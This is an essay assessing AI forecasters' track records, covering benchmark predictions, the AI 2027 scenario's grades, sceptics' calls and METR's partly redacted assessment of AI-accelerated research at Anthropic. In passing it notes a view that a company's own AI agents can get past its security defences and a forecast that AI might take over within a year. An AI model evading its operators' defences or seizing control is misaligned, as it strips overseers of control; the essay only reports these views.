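After the result, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that the trend in time horizons had pointed to gold all along. OpenAI's o3 had an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes and was three months old. The post added six months because companies have better models than they release, and assumed that horizons in mathematics double every three months. That gives three doublings, or 160 minutes, comfortably more than the 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. The conclusion depends on those choices:

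| Months of progress | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 months | 160 minutes |
| 9 | 4 months | 95 minutes |
| 3 | 4 months | 34 minutes |
| 3 | 7 months | 27 minutes |

Someone who had published the first row in June 2025 would deserve credit, but in late July it was easy to pick the assumptions that gave the right answer, as a reply to the post suggested.

### Forecasts before and after o3

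OpenAI's o3 provides an unusually clean test, because its FrontierMath score came out in the middle of the AI Digest survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were discussing whether AI progress had hit a wall. OpenAI's December announcement raised the record from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before and after the announcement were forecasting the same thing, the best score at the end of 2025:

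| | Approximate median forecast | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 10% | 40.7% |
| After o3 | 50% | 40.7% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40.7% |

The first two medians are rough, because Epoch AI says only that they were about 30 points below the final score and about 10 points above it. The survey's nearly perfect overall median therefore combined one group whose forecasts were much too low with another whose forecasts were too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its median would have been too low by a factor of four. It would also have been out of date within weeks, because o3 had by then passed the level that the early respondents expected a year later.

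Manifold had the same problem. The highest answer range on its first version of the question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, was "30% - 100%", and users had to move to a new market with more useful ranges. Metaculus' version ended at 42.4%, close to the final score, but only 22 people took part, and they could keep updating their forecasts as new models came out.

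FrontierMath was only about a month old when o3 was announced, so it had no real trend to break, and the jump wouldn't count as a clear one by AI Impacts' standard. The forecasters had to judge how hard the problems were for a new kind of model, and the respondents who answered after o3 had to judge whether similar gains would follow. Past jumps offer little guidance on that. Progress became much faster after the superconductor discoveries of the 1980s, but after the tallest Egyptian pyramid was built, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

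A forecaster who couldn't date the jump could still have allowed for it. Suppose two people both expected a score of about 10%, but one gave a 2% chance to a score above 40% and the other gave 20%. When the score was above 40%, the second person's log score was better by 2.3. Otherwise, that person would have scored only about 0.2 worse. The wider forecast had the better expected log score if the true chance of a result above 40% was more than about 8%.

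### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Both had been among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Benchmarks were a poor guide to results like these. Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century. An unsolved problem also has no partial scores that forecasters could use to plot a trend.

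One dated forecast for the year was much more modest. *hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on its writer's own predictions, lists solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad as the low end of the forecast for mathematics. Because this is only a minimum, it neither rules out nor predicts much stronger results.

Anyone who claims to have foreseen the autumn's results should be able to show which problems they named, by what date, and with what probability. Predicting that AI will solve some famous problem is far easier than naming which one. If 50 famous problems each had an independent 2% chance of being solved in a given year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one being solved that year. Two solutions within three months do not count as two separate successes for a forecaster, since the same improvement in AI probably made both possible.

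### Has anyone called both the date and the size?

Howe foresaw a sudden jump, but in a known ability and in models far smaller than commercial ones. Among the forecasts of public milestones above, the people who bet on Olympiad gold came closest, because they named an achievement and a deadline. But the deadline was several years away, so it said little about when gold would come, and after the 2024 silver medal, gold was more of a next step than a break in a trend. o3's FrontierMath score was a real surprise, and the typical respondent missed both its date and its size. A dissenter who expects jumps can therefore reasonably ask others to put more probability on very high outcomes, but has much less basis for asking them to believe in a particular year.

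## How have forecasters who departed from the consensus done?

To judge a dissenting forecast, we need to know what the person claimed and when, what most people expected at the time, what happened, and how open the wording was to interpretation. For most famous predictions about AI, at least one of these is missing. Few came with a probability, and hardly any surveys exist from the early decades to compare them with.

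### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both predictions as failures, and there is little doubt that both were wrong, although Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

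Minsky's forecast was also far from those of his colleagues. In a 1972 survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, hardly any of the 67 computer scientists expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within ten years. Simon came closer on a narrower question. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39.

The archive holds only failed predictions and open ones, so it can't show how often bold predictions succeed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a broader sample of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had failed were similar to those still open.

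People usually criticize enthusiasts for always placing advanced AI a couple of decades away, but today that pattern fits the consensus better. The LEAP experts' date of 2050 and the researcher survey's date of 2047 were each 24 years away when given. A forecaster who says 2028 avoids the pattern, but so did Minsky, whose forecast was wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. An August 2026 article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. Hinton had combined a claim about reading images with a claim about jobs. He has since said that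 he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis, a different and much more defensible prediction.

### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it can't tell it from a human. He later bet money on it. For comparison, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and got a median date of 2040 for human-level AI.

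Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions did worse. Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviewing the records of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, in 2022 and finding both their results and their reasoning generally wrong. Kurzweil's 2029 date may still prove right. It rested mainly on the steady growth of computing power, which a forecaster can extrapolate correctly while being wrong about most of the resulting products.

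In 2011, Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He has kept 2028 as his 50% date. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that his forecast now meant a 50% chance within three years.

Legg's original curve gave AGI a 10% chance by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Once 2018 had passed without AGI, the even-odds date moved to where the curve reaches 55% (the 10% already ruled out plus half of the remaining 90%), which is later than 2028. By staying at 2028, he was implicitly claiming that progress had gone better than he expected.

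The Metaculus date has moved to within two years of Legg's, while the LEAP experts' date is still more than two decades from his. This counts somewhat in Legg's favor, but we picked him out in hindsight. Other people also named dates in 2011, and those who said 2018 or 2070 are not asked about their forecasts now.

### Before ChatGPT: Gwern and Kokotajlo

In May 2020, soon after OpenAI described GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" that simply training larger neural networks on more data would keep producing new abilities, and that most researchers refused to believe this. In 2021, more than a year after the essay appeared, Hypermind forecasters still badly underestimated how fast scores on MATH would rise, which suggests that Gwern had a point.

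Gwern's essay gave no date for human-level AI and no scores for future models, so nobody can calculate how accurate it was. The direction of its central claim has held up very well. But later gains also came from training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and from letting them reason longer before answering. These could count as more scaling or, on a stricter reading, as new ideas.

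Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021) forecast AI progress year by year. It correctly predicted popular chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and programs that chain many model calls together to carry out longer tasks. It predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. It also gave AI propaganda a large role and predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological territories, which hasn't happened.

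Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was then 2029, whereas the 2022 survey of researchers gave 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The technology has since developed in the direction he predicted, but he attached no probabilities to the story. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full, so a fair grader has to score the steps separately, and readers may disagree about which steps count.

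### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but news reports often treated it as their expected date. Their median dates for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland, because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

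In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It converted each result into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 0.65. The last row below comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

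| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Top company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

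The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within categories first, which was sensible because seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives more flattering results, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The time horizon curve that the team published alongside the scenario also contained an error. METR's measurements moved at 0.66 times the pace of that curve and 1.04 times the pace of the curve the model should have produced. We count the published curve as the forecast because it is the one readers saw in April 2025, and we apply the same standard to everyone else.

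In the scenario, the transition to superintelligence ran from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026 and gave a range of 70–90% in its August update. By then it had dropped the older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-Bench had been a clear miss, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

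Earlier outside reviews were more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were about one month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, and noted that the earliest predictions were the easiest to verify.

The scenario's largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which barely changed in the poll the team had chosen. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and a leading company being secure against organised criminals and insiders. The team doesn't think any company is that secure, because a company's own AI agents can get past its defences. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors has also acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than feared. So the scenario was more accurate on technology and money than on politics and public opinion,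 much like Kokotajlo's story from 2021.

The scenario can be compared with a crowd, the AI Digest respondents, who were already enthusiasts and made similar forecasts a few months earlier. Both expected too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified. The scenario was closer on revenue, with a forecast about 10% too low for one company, while the respondents were almost 50% too low for three. Part of that gap reflects the outdated starting figure the respondents received.

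### The authors change their minds twice

During 2025 the team's dates moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier again:

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's first date, 2060, was the ordinary view at the time. He explains that he had discounted short timelines because people drawn to AI safety tend to hold them. That rule is reasonable, and the previous sections give reasons to want one, but he has since moved the resulting date more than 25 years earlier.

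The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later in 2025 for several reasons. Lifland corrected errors in the team's model, and METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The team's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), then put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. A few months of data reversed this shift. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to replace programmers, from three years of work to one.

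By August the team had a method that relies less on time horizons. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and guessed that AI could replace programmers at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The team found it encouraging that two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

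The authors disagreed a good deal about how late full automation of coding might come. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give each author's range:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

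Less than three months later the team, which had expected faster progress than almost anyone, announced that its forecasts had been too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Its log score on that question is therefore below −3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' −3.8 on Olympiad gold.

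All the authors now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, AI will be good enough that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Much of this rests on one rough estimate from METR, which would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The 1.7 matches 2 raised to the power 0.8, and replacing the 2 with 1.3 gives only 1.2. One of the team's new forecasts, February 2027, also depends on METR's figure, because the team took the model that had just failed and kept only the simulated futures that agreed with that figure. This filtering won't fix the model if its structure is wrong. The team says it rushed the post out and couldn't settle on why the model had failed.

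The size of a forecaster's swings is also evidence of whether they overreact to news. If a forecaster is calibrated, nobody can predict the direction of their next change of mind. So if they start at probability p, the squares of their changes, added up until the question resolves, should average p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome. Suppose Kokotajlo gave AGI before 2028 a 50% chance in January 2025, 20% a year later and 50% again now. The 20% is a guess, but the others are close to his stated views. The squares of his two 0.3 changes add up to 0.18, when the expected total for the whole period was 0.25. Because he is back at 50%, we should expect another 0.25 on average before the question resolves, which would bring the total to 0.43. This is a weak sign that he moved too far on the news of 2025, or is moving too far now.

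### Those who expected slower progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. Three months later, AI passed 50% on the MATH benchmark, about three years ahead of the crowd's forecast. His defenders could say he meant reliability and reasoning in general, and models do still produce false statements. "Hitting a wall" is vague enough to allow that reading, so the claim is hard to score, but anyone who took it as a forecast of test results would have done badly.

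Marcus's dated predictions have done better. He said that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judged correct. The tasks come from his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two set out the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and the tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-quality books. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. The odds favour Brundage only if the probability that AI succeeds is above about 91% (10/11).

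In the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, Brundage is the dissenter. In January 2025, the small crowd on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Marcus does win, the dissenter will have lost. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) counts approximately zero of the ten tasks as solved by September 2026, but he is a party to the bet, and the judges will decide the outcome.

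The same is true of his successes against company leaders. In 2024 he offered to bet against Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and he was right. But none of the consensus forecasts in this report put AGI anywhere near that date, so he only had to agree with the consensus to be right.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, however powerful the model was, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

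In 2023 he argued that language models are doomed because they write one small piece of text, called a token, at a time, and errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the answer off course, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000), and a 5,000-token answer only 0.7% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Models now often notice mistakes and go back, and the growth in time horizons would be hard to explain if they didn't. He also predicted that nobody sensible would be using such models five years later. That prediction runs to early 2028 and looks unlikely to come true.

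Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, has made sceptical forecasts that are much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than", and he has reviewed it every year since. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expected driverless cars to spread more slowly than carmakers were promising. He was right for years, though driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. He recently told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use comes close to 1% of a person's productivity.

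Brooks also expected a widely recognised successor to the deep learning of 2018 to appear between 2023 and 2027, based on work already published by 2018. He counts the language models that became famous in 2023 as that successor, and the paper that introduced their design dates from 2017. But he grades his own predictions, and critics might say that language models are still deep learning.

Whether a forecaster counts as a sceptic depends on whom they are compared with. In 2025 Ege Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years, which makes him a sceptic among people who worry about AI. But the LEAP experts gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, four years after Erdil's deadline, even assuming that AGI comes this century. If AGI and the full automation of remote work are roughly comparable, Erdil expects faster progress than they do.

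Erdil reasoned that current revenue growth would lead to full automation if it continued, but that a slowdown was more likely. The slowdown hasn't begun. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, which superforecasters had not expected even by December. This is only modest evidence against the 30%, since nine years remain.

The boldest economic scepticism proved wrong. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Luu found that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

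The sceptics' claim that has held up best is that AI has had little visible effect on the whole economy. Marcus makes this point with productivity figures, and Todd agrees that large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared, but adds that he and most other forecasters expected this. Where there was a number to check, the crowd was too cautious. Most members of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. So the sceptics were right that changes in the economy would lag behind test scores, but if they meant that people wouldn't use or pay for AI, they were wrong.

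### Two forecasters with numbers on both sides

Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, and graded them a year later on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made her forecast out of date almost immediately. Her revenue forecast was far too low, at about $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world usefulness. She came third of 421, but her revenue forecast was barely above the crowd's $16 billion, so her rank doesn't mean that she saw what the crowd missed.

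Her forecasts for the end of 2026 will probably err differently. She expected a score of around 80% on FrontierMath's original problems, but Todd reports a best score of 94% in September. Her median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also gave a 10% chance that an AI company could dismiss all its technical staff by the end of the year and slow down by less than a quarter. Since her errors are not all in the same direction, readers can't improve her forecasts just by assuming faster progress.

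Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most members. His forecasts for the first two measures below were still much too low, while he considered the third on track in October 2026:

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
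| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | More than 3 hours by spring 2026 |

He explains that a faster trend had started in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. If capability rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

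AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict one, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

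Forecasters can score badly by being early, though. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The forecast missed by about nine months. Its log score for 2025 is −0.92, while someone who thought the idea absurd and said 1% would have scored −0.01. The forecaster who said 60% was much closer to the truth in direction than the surveyed researchers, but a one-year question doesn't reward that.

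### The calls side by side

The consensus column uses the survey or crowd forecast closest in time to each claim, which is sometimes a few years away. Outcomes are as of early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Claim | Consensus | Outcome | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | No survey | Wrong | Clear |
| Minsky, 1970 | Average human intelligence by 1978 | Well over ten years | Wrong | Clear, if quoted correctly |
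| Kurzweil, 1999 | Turing test passed by 2029 | Human-level AI by 2040 | Open | Fairly clear |
| Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | 2040 | Open | Clear odds, loose milestone |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists by 2021–2026 | Unclear | Wrong on jobs | Two claims in one |
| Brooks, 2018 | No dog-like robot before 2048 | Unclear | Holding | Clear, can't succeed early |
| Gwern, 2020 | Larger networks keep gaining abilities | Slow gains on tests | Right in direction | No dates or scores |
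| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Chatbots, huge training runs, early agents by 2026 | AGI around 2060 | Right on technology, wrong on propaganda | Detailed, no probabilities |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone can't teach everyday physics | Unclear | Wrong on his example | Clear example |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Slow gains on tests | Wrong on test scores | Vague |
| Marcus, 2025 | At most four of ten tasks solved by the end of 2025 | Probably agreed | Right | Needs a judge |
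| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Coding automated in early 2027 | AGI around 2047 | 65–90% of the pace | Detailed, most likely year only |
| Erdil, 2025 | 30% chance that AI automates remote work by 2035 | 25% by 2039 | Open | Clear |

Everyone in the table is there because they are well known, and people become well known partly for being dramatically right or wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often dissenters succeed. *2025 in AI predictions* warns of a similar bias in its own list. Most of the predictions about 2025 that it evaluated overestimated AI progress, probably because people who expect little rarely announce it. Crowds answering fixed questions, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress.

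### Who did it more than once?

Beating the consensus on several measures in one year can amount to beating it only once. Todd's forecasts were above the LEAP panel's on three measures, and all three came out high. Suppose the panel gave the faster trend a 30% chance of continuing and he gave it 50%. Once the trend continued, all three measures were bound to come out high. Together they would favour him by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 to one, and ten more benchmarks that depended on the same trend would not change that ratio.

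Some records can't be compared with a consensus. The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next year and grades the previous ones. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. The predictions cover company deals, regulation and research, so they are far more independent of one another than a set of benchmark scores. Most of the misses were too early. For example, the 2018 report predicted that chip firms in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war, and export controls on chips were central to the trade war by 2022. But the predictions have no probabilities, and nobody recorded what other people expected, so a hit rate of 48% might be excellent or poor.

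Among those who expected faster progress, Kokotajlo has the best claim to have beaten the consensus. His 2021 story and the 2025 scenario are nearly four years apart, and the second needed its own judgement because chatbots were widely known by then. In 2021 he forecast the direction of language models more accurately than the researchers and crowds of the time. In 2025 he and his co-authors forecast revenue more accurately than an enthusiastic crowd. I would count both as successes, though the second is small and neither is based on a formal score. They may also reflect the effect Denrell and Fang described, in which bold forecasters catch more of the extreme outcomes simply by predicting more of them. Kokotajlo's failures on China, propaganda and public concern are a reason to take his political forecasts less seriously than his technological ones.

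Brooks has the best claim to have beaten the consensus. He was right that driverless cars would take longer than their makers promised, and that something new in AI would arrive on roughly the schedule he gave. These were different questions that called for opposite judgements about speed. But the carmakers' promises were marketing, and it isn't clear that a well-informed crowd in 2018 believed them.

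Legg may end up with the most impressive forecast of anyone here, but it is only one forecast, and its target date is 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner made money from a forecast like Kokotajlo's and then lost much of it through borrowing, so his returns are weak evidence of a second independent success. Marcus has been right several times, mostly when the crowd agreed with him. His clearest departures from the crowd, on test scores in 2022 and mathematics in 2025, went badly.

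## Do people inside AI companies forecast better?

Two of the dissenters in the last section, Legg and Kokotajlo, have worked at AI companies, though Kokotajlo made his best-known forecasts before he joined OpenAI and after he left. Employees see new models months before the public does, and they also see training results and plans for future training runs. An employee who beats the consensus may have good judgement, or may have seen the answer early. Good judgement should carry over to new questions, but an advantage from private information shrinks once that information is public, as it does in financial markets.

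### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November 2026, outsiders got an unusual look at what insiders know. METR had a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

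The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 a year since. METR put the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. The index also consists mostly of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of them.

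The same data also fit a less dramatic explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and suspected a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, then growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the gain next year would be about 24 points instead of 29.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

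### What the public couldn't see

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The published report includes the index but not the estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of possible bottlenecks or the evidence for ruling out compute. Readers can therefore check the 1.9 to some extent, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

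Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising the redactions.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement would also have been true if the figure were 1.2, which would imply a very different forecast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*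 (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### How outsiders changed their forecasts

Five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, and Lifland and colleagues named those findings as the biggest reason. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as they had projected for about April 2027 in *AI 2027*, five months ahead of schedule.

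Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, but she didn't work on the investigation or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If they used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
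2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling it through work alone requires nine times as much work. The range becomes four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that AI multiplied their work by about 12, so the two figures roughly agree. Outsiders had good reasons to discount such estimates. When heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain, the LessWrong user wunan didn't believe it, because an earlier METR study had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed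 the questions. Cotra's result makes the staff's estimates more credible, but it relies on METR's guess that AI caused most of the speed-up, and the evidence for that is redacted.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, shifted strongly towards expecting AI research to be fully automated earlier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) changed his mind less about whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down later. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano now thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, though he had expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky when they made their Olympiad bet.

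### Were the signs already public?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, replied that forecasters "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". He has a point. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, although some colleagues disagreed. Kwa (2026) based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's published claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic had itself published an estimate that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's findings.

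But the public evidence was also consistent with a smaller estimate. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so its finding didn't show that AI was speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could have seen one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change. He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

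The public evidence therefore showed the direction, but much of the evidence about size was private. An outsider who had published a figure near 1.9 before November would deserve credit for judgement, but one who only said afterwards that it was obvious would not.

### Company leaders' dated predictions

If private information gives insiders a large advantage, the people who see the most of it should forecast noticeably better. Three chief executives have made well-known predictions with dates.

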